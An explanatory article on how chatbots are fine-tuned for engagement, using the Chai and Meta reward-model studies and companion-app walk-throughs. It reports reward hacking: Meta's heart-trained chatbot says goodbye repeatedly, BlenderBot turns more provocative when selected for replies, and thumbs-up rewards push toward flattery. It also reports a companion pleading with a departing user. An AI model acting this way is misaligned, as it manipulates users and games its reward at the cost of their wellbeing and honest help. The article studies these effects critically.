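# Engagement-Optimised Fine-Tuning of Conversational AI: How It Is Done, Detected and Regulated

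## What engagement-optimised fine-tuning is

Engagement-optimised fine-tuning is further training of a chatbot's language model, meant to make people use the chatbot more. Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. Companies measure it from user behaviour, such as messages per session or days of use per month. A related measure, retention, is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after first use. Companies tuned games and social networks to increase these measures long before chatbots were popular. With a chatbot, the tuning can change the conversation itself, including how warm a reply is and whether it ends in a question.

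### How a chatbot is made

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can reproduce many facts but cannot hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model that had only been pre-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009.

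Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into one that answers users. Developers write or collect example conversations in which an assistant responds well, and train the model to predict those responses. The model learns the question-and-answer format and a general manner of responding.

Example responses are a poor way to teach a model which of two decent answers people would prefer. To teach this, developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response is usually calculated as 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means a chance of about 88 per cent. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates responses,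 the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), established this sequence for chatbots.

Many of the changes made in the last stage are to style. Lambert compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the worry a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run before resting. The advice is nearly the same, but most people would probably rather reply to the second. Lambert also warns that the reward is "at best a proxy objective", so if developers optimise for it too hard, the model scores higher but gets worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

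For mathematics and code, developers can now avoid part of this problem because a program can check whether an answer is right, but no program can check a bedtime chat that way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, gives this lack of objective tests as one reason why conversational models are harder to improve than assistants. Social chatbots do, however, have many user signals, which are recorded actions such as replying, regenerating an answer or pressing thumbs-up. Engagement-optimised fine-tuning uses these signals. The training process stays the same, but the score now represents, wholly or partly, the chance that the user will continue the conversation, as in the experiments published by Meta and the companion-app company Chai.

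After training ends, the weights stay fixed and the company steers the model with text. Before each reply, the model receives a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see, followed by the conversation so far. In Meta's product, a description of the character comes between the two.

### Three ways to raise engagement

A company that wants people to use its chatbot more can change the model's weights, its instructions or the app around it. Only changing the weights is fine-tuning. This affects every conversation with the model and, unlike new instructions, leaves no text that an outsider could read and object to.

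Instructing a model to keep users engaged costs less than fine-tuning it to do so. An operator can add a line telling the model to end every reply with a question, measure engagement for a week, and then remove the line. The instructions can also come from users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that the three with marketplaces for user-made characters pay users in virtual currency for creating popular ones. Such schemes favour character descriptions that hold people's attention.

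The app itself offers the widest choice of tools, most of them borrowed from mobile games. Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted walk-throughs in November 2025, before and after paying for a subscription. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky placed this reward on the subscription screen. Linky and Paradot also rewarded users for switching on notifications. All three used levels to track the "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Paradot announced that the character was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the user clicked to see them.

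A user encounters all of this at once. When Rauh and colleagues told their Nomi character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply included "Wait, please don't go!" That line could have come from fine-tuning, from an instruction to act attached, or from the model continuing the role-play in the most obvious way. It was a single message, and they do not treat it as a test of the model, but the problem is more general. Of 171 instances in which an app presented its character as human-like, they traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text that the model generated, and could not assign the other 20. For those 84, researchers cannot tell from a walk-through whether the behaviour came from the model's weights or its instructions.

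### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is one that a company builds or markets to simulate a friend, partner or character. Users can typically set its appearance, age and life story. Replika begins with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health, then shows the character living in a furnished room and keeping a diary of what it "did" while the user was away. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is meant instead to act as what Nie and colleagues call an "omnipotent oracle", which people expect to know things and get them right.

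People do not keep to this division. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5 per cent of respondents said they had used AI for emotional support, though this presumably includes a lot of occasional use. They also cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72 per cent had tried AI companions and 33 per cent used them for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. Meta's characters are available inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people already talk to their friends.

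General assistants are by far the larger market. In 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would use generative AI apps for 36 billion hours in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier, and spend more than $4 billion in them.

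The companion figures are older and much smaller. Rauh and colleagues report 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Those 337 took in $82 million in the first half of 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures, reported by Appetizer Mobile (2025). That is about 2 per cent of Sensor Tower's total for the first half of 2026, although the two firms may define their categories differently. The $82 million covers only mobile apps sold as companions, so it leaves out people who use a general assistant as a confidant. A rule confined to products marketed as "companions" would not cover those people either.

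### Why companies want engagement

Subscriptions are the clearest reason to optimise for engagement. When OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, it reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, according to Search Engine Land, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying. Subscription revenue depends on people returning to the app, since subscribers who stop using it tend to cancel and free users who leave don't subscribe. A flat monthly fee rewards retention rather than long sessions in themselves, because each extra reply adds computing costs but no revenue.

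Advertising changes that calculation, because each further conversation is another place to put an advertisement. HiWaifu, one of the apps in the walk-throughs, played an unskippable full-screen video every time a chat opened. OpenAI's advertising business is newer and growing fast. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published by OpenAI on 31 August, reported $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue less than 200 days after launch and said that advertising helps keep a free version available. By early December OpenAI's finance chief put the figure at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualised figures scale a recent period up to a full year, and this one followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak; before the holidays the rate was $2 billion. The growth shows that OpenAI has more to gain from extra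 use than it had a year ago, but it is not evidence that the company trains ChatGPT to be hard to leave.

Investors also watch usage. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent about a year later, according to data from Apptopia. Fortune (2026) reported that the fall could complicate OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

People's conversations with a chatbot also provide training data. Meta's team collected conversations from each model it released, filtered them, and used them to train the next. The more people talk to a chatbot, the more material its owner has for improving it. If the owner is training for engagement, this creates a feedback loop in which more conversations help make the chatbot more engaging, which leads to more conversations.

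### Early systems

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started from a complaint about the dialogue models of the time, which fell back on "I don't know" whatever the question. They objected to that reply because it "closes the conversation down". Their remedy was to let two copies of a model talk to each other and to reward each reply with a weighted sum:

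reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

To score ease of answering, the researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and calculated how likely a standard model was to respond with one of them. The less likely that was, the higher the reward. They also rewarded new information, which meant not repeating the model's own previous turn, and coherence, which meant fitting what had come before. When asked its age in one sample, the older model answered that it was 16, while the retrained model gave the same answer and asked why the other speaker wanted to know. The retrained model's simulated conversations also lasted longer. The reward was based on the researchers' own guess at what keeps a conversation going, not on real users' behaviour.

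Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes it as the first widely deployed social chatbot. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team built it around one metric, expected conversation-turns per session, which is the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot before a session ends. That average was 5 for the first version. It reached 23 in August 2016 and was still 23 in July 2018, by which time XiaoIce had 660 million active users. XiaoIce was a collection of separate components, and the team improved it largely by trial and error, adding about one new skill a week. The whole product was designed for engagement, but fine-tuning in the modern sense played little part.

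### Useful, or hard to leave

Zhou and colleagues averaged the number of turns in a conversation over one to six months of use and also tracked the number of active users, because a count of turns can mislead. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people will not return to it. People may also prefer a chatbot that books a ticket quickly, even though this shortens the conversation.

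This deals with chatbots that people get tired of, but not with chatbots that people would like to use less and can't, because long-run use rises in that case too. Some of the evidence in the XiaoIce paper can be read either way. It describes a man who tried out the chatbot's functions in his first session, was talking to it almost daily after seven weeks, and two weeks later turned to it whenever he needed someone to talk to. Zhou and colleagues present this as a successful emotional connection. It might equally be the start of emotional dependence, meaning reliance that he would find hard to reduce and that displaces other support. We can't tell from his messages, which don't show whether he had friends to call or ever tried to stop. The paper also offers the longest sessions on record, including one of 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, as a sign that XiaoIce was forming long-term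 relationships. In the same passage, the team reports a 30-minute timeout on each session, "for the sake of the user's health".

Measures of engagement do not distinguish use that benefits the user from use that does not. Someone who opens an app each evening to practise Spanish and someone who opens it because the character sounded hurt yesterday add the same amount to retention, and a model trained on retention learns equally from both. Engagement is excessive when a product's design pushes use beyond what serves the user, or beyond what the user would endorse on reflection. A company that counts only messages and return visits cannot tell whether its product does either.

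## Turning user behaviour into a training signal

A developer who wants to train a chatbot for engagement must first choose which user signal the reward model should predict. Chai Research and Meta have published enough detail to show how much this choice matters. Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, described its method in 2023. Meta described a different method, for its general assistant Meta AI, in 2025.

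### What Chai measured

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assume that people who enjoy a social chatbot will talk to it for longer and return more often. They define four measures:

- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a session.
- Retry rate is the share of the chatbot's responses that users regenerate at least once, using a button that asks for another answer.
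- Star rating is the share of rated responses that get at least a chosen number of stars, out of four. The app asks for a rating on 5 per cent of responses.
- Day-30 retention is retention measured on the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation.

Chai Research most wants to raise retention, which it calls the "north star" in a blog post about the same work. Measuring retention takes a month, during which thousands of new users have to stay assigned to the same chatbot, and a bad chatbot will drive some of them away. Conversation length takes about twelve hours to measure, so Chai used it to screen new reward models and ran the month-long test only on those that beat the previous best.

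Average conversation length is hard to work with because a few conversations are extremely long. Of the 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, half lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent ran to more than 500 and 0.1 per cent to more than 5,000. Because of these extremes, the average does not stabilise as more conversations are added. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a sensible statistical fix, but it excludes more than 6,000 conversations of over 500 messages from that day alone, which anyone worried about excessive engagement would want to examine first.

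### Labels without annotators

Chai argued that paid annotators are expensive and poor judges of whether a response is engaging, so it labelled each response according to what the user did next. In the simplest version, a response gets a 1 if the user replied to it and a 0 if not. If someone receives five responses and leaves without replying to the fifth, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

Irvine and colleagues call this setting K=1, where K is the number of further messages a user must send for a response to count as engaging. With K=2, the labels for the same conversation become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, on the theory that the conversation was already becoming less engaging before the user left. They found that K=2 worked somewhat better and that raising K further did not help, but the paper is unfinished in places and gives the size of the gain as "X%".

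These labels are often wrong. A user who stops replying because their bus has arrived leaves a 0 on a good response, and a user who writes back to complain leaves a 1 on a bad one. Chai relied on the volume of its data to compensate. According to its blog post, the app was serving over 70 million responses a day, of which users regenerated about 20 per cent (14 million), edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent. There were also some 6 million conversation endings a day. With that much data, interruptions such as the bus average out because they follow good and bad responses alike, but complaints don't, because an irritating response is more likely to provoke one.

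The reward model was a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It read the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of a conversation and estimated the probability that the newest response would earn a 1. The chatbot was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate responses, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 4).

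Best-of-N selection doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it is not strictly engagement-optimised fine-tuning. Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Users get a similar result either way, because best-of-N selection shows them only the candidate response that the reward model scores as most engaging.

Raising N, the number of candidates, from four to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9 per cent, and raising it to sixteen by 13.6 per cent, but each doubling also doubled the computing bill. When Chai artificially delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

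### Longer chats and returning users

Chai tested its reward models with A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version and others the current one, then compare their behaviour. Between 62,000 and 24 million rows of training data (each row being one response with the conversation before it), every tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With 24 million rows, conversations were about 50 per cent longer than with no reward model, though about 14 points of that came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a rival cannot easily match by spending more on computing.

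The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70 per cent longer and retention more than 30 per cent higher in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. Both figures are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30 per cent gain raises that to 13.

The abstract also presents the gain in retention as a result of the longer conversations, which the month-long test does not support. That test compared three reward models with having none:

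| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding responses that got a reply from the user produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding responses that users did not regenerate barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The difference in retention is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real.

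The reason is less clear. All three reward models cut the retry rate by about the same amount, roughly 8 per cent, so fewer retries cannot be the whole explanation, even if users retry responses they dislike and are more likely to return to a chatbot that disappoints them less often. Perhaps the responses differed in some way that Chai did not measure.

Star ratings were a weaker signal. Users gave four stars to 84.3 per cent of the responses they rated and one star to 1.6 per cent, so the ratings did little to distinguish between decent responses. A reward model that predicted whether a response would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent. One that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error, so avoiding bad responses seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

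In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers added average time spent per visiting user as a metric, writing that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". This was an odd change after the 2023 results, since time spent is closer to conversation length than to retention. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview recorded after the 2023 paper, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the company had replaced its 30-day tests with user ratings that take about three hours to collect. By then the app was generating 16 candidates for each reply. He described a simple reward model as one that predicts whether the user will respond, trained on 50 million messages. He also said he could make any model 20 per cent funnier by training it to swear, and wondered whether that sort of gain was superficial.

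### What a chatbot does to get a reply

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people stayed, but not what kind of response kept them there. Pang, Roller and colleagues examined the responses themselves in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, to train several reward models that differed only in their training labels. One used Chai's K=1 rule. For each message, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate responses and the reward model picked one.

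Selecting the responses most likely to get a reply made BlenderBot more abrasive. The share of controversial responses rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Crowdworkers did not prefer the new responses to the originals. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected responses may provoke the user into writing back once more. A reward model that instead predicted a joyful reply of at least five words cut controversial responses to 8.5 per cent, and crowdworkers preferred the responses it selected to the originals by 9.5 points.

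These results are somewhat uncertain, partly because a language model classified the responses, although its labels matched the researchers' more than 90 per cent of the time. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 responses for each version, and with so few the rise in controversial responses could just about be chance. Selecting for replies also increased the share of responses that asked the user for information, from 32.5 to 47.5 per cent. Much of that increase did not depend on user behaviour, because the share reached 43 per cent when the researchers just picked the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

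### Meta's heart reactions

Meta AI users can press and hold a response to add a heart, though only about 0.1 per cent of responses receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as their signal because they are clearly positive, Meta has enough of them, and users who give them tend to come back.

To check the link with retention, they compared what new users did on their first day with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14. Users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of returning (an odds ratio of 1.08). That is roughly the difference between a 50 and a 52 per cent chance of returning. The odds ratio was 1.05 for a thumbs-up and 0.93 for a thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but the result is still a correlation.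 People who like Meta AI are presumably more likely both to give hearts and to return, so persuading users to give more hearts would not necessarily bring anyone back.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million responses. Only about 1,000 would have had hearts at the natural rate, so they added more examples with hearts to raise the share to 10 per cent. The reward model scores a response that received a heart higher than one that did not about 85 per cent of the time.

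The reward model also predicted how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the reward model's scores for each, and compared these averages with the change in heart rate when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ten versions is a small sample, but the result suggests that a company can estimate how users will react to a new model before releasing it. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict, because it is long-term and may have little to do with any particular response.

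For the main experiment they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this time changing the chatbot's weights. The training combined rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts. They trained three chatbots, with hearts weighted 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and each then answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
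| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000, but the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. Safety got worse when hearts were given any weight, though tripling that weight did not worsen it further. This may be partly because people rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, which barely helped, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

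Most of the visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

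### Rewarding goodbyes

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In Meta's training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to have received one. The fine-tuned chatbots said goodbye more often, and both versions trained on hearts ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as before. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished them well for the rest of the day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot said goodbye in a new way each time.

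This is reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training signal in ways its designers did not want. The repeated goodbyes appeared only in the version with the highest weight on hearts, and Han and colleagues say such behaviour puts a hard limit on how far they can optimise for the signal.

Chai's reply label and Meta's hearts both come from users, but training on the reply label made Chai's conversations longer, while training on hearts led Meta's chatbot to end them. So we can't predict much about a chatbot's behaviour from a company's statement that it trains on user feedback, unless we also know which feedback it uses and how much weight that feedback carries.

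A chatbot that ends conversations is not necessarily better for people. When a user said their day was going badly, the original chatbot ended its reply with "What's on your mind?" The version trained on hearts listed places to find support instead, though some people would have wanted the question. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three chatbots, so we do not know whether users who gave more hearts also came back more often.

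### Comparing the signals

A thumbs-up has some of the same problems as a heart. Nie and colleagues, working on Meta's social characters, found that users tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and not when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. A reward model trained on thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses models trained on simulated user feedback to study a worse possibility, that a chatbot will learn to manipulate or deceive users who are vulnerable to it.

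Developers can also train on users' follow-up messages. "That's wrong" is more informative than a missing heart, but most messages contain no such clear feedback. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages into positive, negative and neutral, and found that about 86 per cent of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous response. It also found users complaining about correct refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that praise was rare and tended to follow slightly more toxic prompts, partly because users praised chatbots for answering requests that the chatbots should have refused. Training a model to favour praised responses and avoid criticised ones could therefore make it worse.

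The table below compares these signals. Researchers have observed the farewells and the longer answers in practice, and there is some evidence for provocation. The entries on gaming retries and retention are inferences from how those signals work.

| Signal | What it captures | Main sources of noise | Delay | How a chatbot can game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | Whether a response drew another message | People leave for unrelated reasons; complaints count as replies | Minutes | Provoking the user, asking needless questions |
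| Conversation length | How much people use the chatbot in one sitting | A few huge conversations; misunderstandings add messages | End of session | Dragging out something it could finish quickly |
| Retry | Dislike of a particular response | Some people regenerate out of curiosity | Seconds | Giving inoffensive or flattering answers |
| Star rating | A stated opinion of one response | Few people answer, and most give top marks | Seconds | Superficial appeal, such as swearing |
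| Heart | Warmth towards a response | Very rare; clusters at the end of conversations | Seconds to minutes | Affectionate farewells |
| Thumbs-up | Approval of a response | People skip useful clarifying questions | Seconds to minutes | Flattery, longer answers |
| Wording of the next message | Praise, correction or complaint | Most messages contain no feedback | Minutes | Answering requests it should refuse |
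| Day-30 retention | Whether people keep coming back | Price, notifications, rival apps, changes in people's lives | 30 days | Making users feel unable to leave |

Retention is the hardest of these signals to game through wording alone, and a chatbot that kept dismissing its users would probably score badly on it. But it is difficult to train on, because someone who is still active after a month may have read hundreds of responses, and the data doesn't show which, if any, brought them back. Chai dealt with this in 2023 by training on signals that arrive within minutes and using retention to choose between the resulting models.

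## Training, testing and releasing a model for engagement

Meta, like Irvine and colleagues at Chai, trains on quick signals and judges the results on slower ones. Nie and colleagues describe the whole cycle for the model behind the characters that people create and chat with in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built fifteen versions of this model. It tested the first seven mostly in-house, opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and released eight more versions by March 2025, one every three to six weeks.

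Engagement is the stated goal, but no training algorithm can optimise it directly, because no formula links a change in the model's weights to the number of people who open a chat the next day. Meta therefore trains reward models as a proxy for engagement, adjusts the chatbot modestly to score higher on them, measures what users do, and repeats the process.

### Live conversations and annotators

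Each cycle starts with a sample of users' conversations with the current version. Meta filters the conversations for privacy and safety, groups similar ones and discards near-duplicates. At least 10 per cent of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no more than 3 per cent may come from any single character. Meta also balances short and long conversations, partly for what the report calls "power user retention".

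Annotators then see a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, and rank the responses by how engaging they are. Some work through finished conversations, while others chat with the character and judge it after every turn. Annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. Meta filters the ranked pairs to limit differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model does not simply learn to prefer longer responses.

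Annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, three annotators judged every pair. Training a reward model on their rankings raised its agreement with a randomly chosen annotator from 59 to 60 per cent. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its agreement with them rose from 67 to 71 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. At this stage, Meta is optimising for the average taste of its annotators, which it can measure only roughly.

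### From rankings to scores

The main reward model learns from these rankings through a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is everything the chatbot reads before responding (the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation), y_c is the response the annotator chose, y_r is the one the annotator rejected, and r is the reward model's score. As in the formula for preferences given earlier, σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, and makes the largest corrections when the rejected response scores much higher. This is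 the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952.

Meta also trains a second reward model that takes both responses as input and picks the better one. It uses this model only to check new versions of the chatbot, because a version that has learned to exploit the quirks of one reward model is less likely to get undeservedly high scores from both.

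Reward models become outdated quickly. When Meta tested them on live chats that annotators held after the training data cutoff, the models picked the preferred response only 50 to 55 per cent of the time. Meta therefore adds new rankings and retrains the reward model in each cycle. By the end of December 2024, its accuracy on all the data collected until then had reached 75 per cent for finished conversations and 65 per cent for live ones.

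### The signals Meta kept

Meta tried five signals from real users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. For most of them, it trained a small model to predict whether a response would trigger the signal. It used two in the end, the ten-minute continuation and the thumbs-up.

Nie and colleagues give consistency as the reason. In a small study, both signals mostly agreed with the annotator-trained reward model about which version was better, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. That is fairly weak support, because version 12 did worse with real users. Nie and colleagues publish no comparable figures for the three signals they dropped.

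Meta uses even the remaining two only to help rank candidate responses when it assembles training examples, and considers them unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Besides the flattery and long-windedness that thumbs-up encourages, Meta found two other problems. Users give a thumbs-up far more readily in some kinds of conversation than in others (romantic role-play and image requests differ widely, for example), so the model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. The model also relies too heavily on how happy the user sounded in the previous turn.

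Meta's reinforcement learning therefore relies mainly on annotators' opinions, whereas Han and colleagues, also at Meta, used predicted heart reactions directly in theirs. A company with Meta's set-up could truthfully deny using reinforcement learning on user behaviour, even though it uses that behaviour to help select training examples and to judge its finished models.

### From scores to a new chatbot

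Meta selects training examples by rejection sampling. For each sampled conversation, it picks a suitable model, generates several candidate responses, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score clears a threshold. This is close to best-of-N selection, except that the best response is added to the training data instead of being shown to a user. Some of the candidates come from a 405-billion-parameter model. Meta considers that model too inefficient to run in the product, so the 70-billion-parameter model that people talk to is trained partly on the larger model's responses.

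Meta then uses supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 70B on the selected responses, mixed with safety examples, demonstrations of tools such as image generation, fixes for known faults, and data from Llama's original training. The original training data is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, and it partly does. Version 7 scored 79.5 per cent on a broad knowledge test, against 83.6 for the standard Llama model, but only 50.5 against 68 on hard mathematics.

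A short round of direct preference optimisation follows. This method trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. Meta uses it to patch urgent safety and style problems.

Most of the optimisation for engagement happens during reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier checkpoints. Meta uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the scores of several responses to the same conversation. It adopted this variant after an A/B test in which the new method beat the previous one by 1.5 per cent on one of the company's engagement measures.

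The reward covers one response at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so the training does not directly teach a character to plan ahead, for example by withholding a secret until the next day. A character could still learn to do this if annotators found cliffhangers engaging.

The choice of training conversations also affects engagement. Taking them from the latest version's traffic instead of older traffic increased one measure of engagement by 10.6 per cent and the other by 1.6 per cent. Meta concentrates on conversations where the candidates' scores vary widely, rather than using the simpler method of picking those with the lowest average score. Long conversations score lower whatever their quality, and the simpler method would have selected role-play and romantic chats four times too often.

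Some stylistic habits grow during training even when the reward model doesn't reward them. In one test, Meta stripped the emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, and the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training conversations as well as monitoring the reward model.

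### Breadth and depth

Before Meta deploys a new version, the model must pass automated checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe responses. Meta then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group, and reports two results.

Engagement breadth is the share of possible user-days on which people were active. Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all. For both, the result is the lift, the percentage by which the test group exceeds the control group:

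- breadth = active user-days ÷ (users × days)
- depth = total engagement ÷ users with any engagement
- lift = 100 × (test ÷ control − 1)

Version 14 had a breadth lift of 8.8 per cent and a depth lift of 11.2 per cent. With 10,000 users in each group, those lifts could come from numbers like these:

| | Control group | Version 14 | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active user-days, out of 70,000 | 7,000 | 7,616 | +8.8% |
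| Messages per active user over the week | 20 | 22.24 | +11.2% |

The days and messages are illustrative. The formal definition of depth mentions only an "aggregate engagement measure", but an appendix gives "total sends" as an example, which suggests that Meta counted messages.

Depth counts only people who used the characters that week, so it can mislead. Suppose 4,000 active users send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts another 400 people who send two each. Depth falls by 8 per cent, even though more people are chatting and nobody is chatting less. A version that put off casual users would raise depth even if the remaining users sent no more messages than before.

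Both measures are also averages, so they don't show how a lift is spread across users. If 3,000 people in each group were active, version 14's lift would amount to 6,720 extra messages, which could come from everyone sending two or three more or from 34 people sending about 200 more each.

### Results after launch

The win rates in this table show how often the main reward model scored the new version's response above the old one's, on prompts from real users and from internal testers. Lifts in italics are too small to distinguish from zero.

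| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | August 2024 | *−0.4%* | *+3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | *+1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | *+0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
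| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | *+0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues claim that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth of engagement. Their table shows six, because breadth fell in version 8, and both gains were statistically clear in only four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). The overall direction is still hard to dispute. If each gain had lasted and compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21 per cent and depth by about 74 per cent. A one-week test cannot show whether the gains lasted, and some of a new version's appeal may be its novelty. Total engagement also rises in Meta's chart, though the researchers say that model updates do not explain all of the increase.

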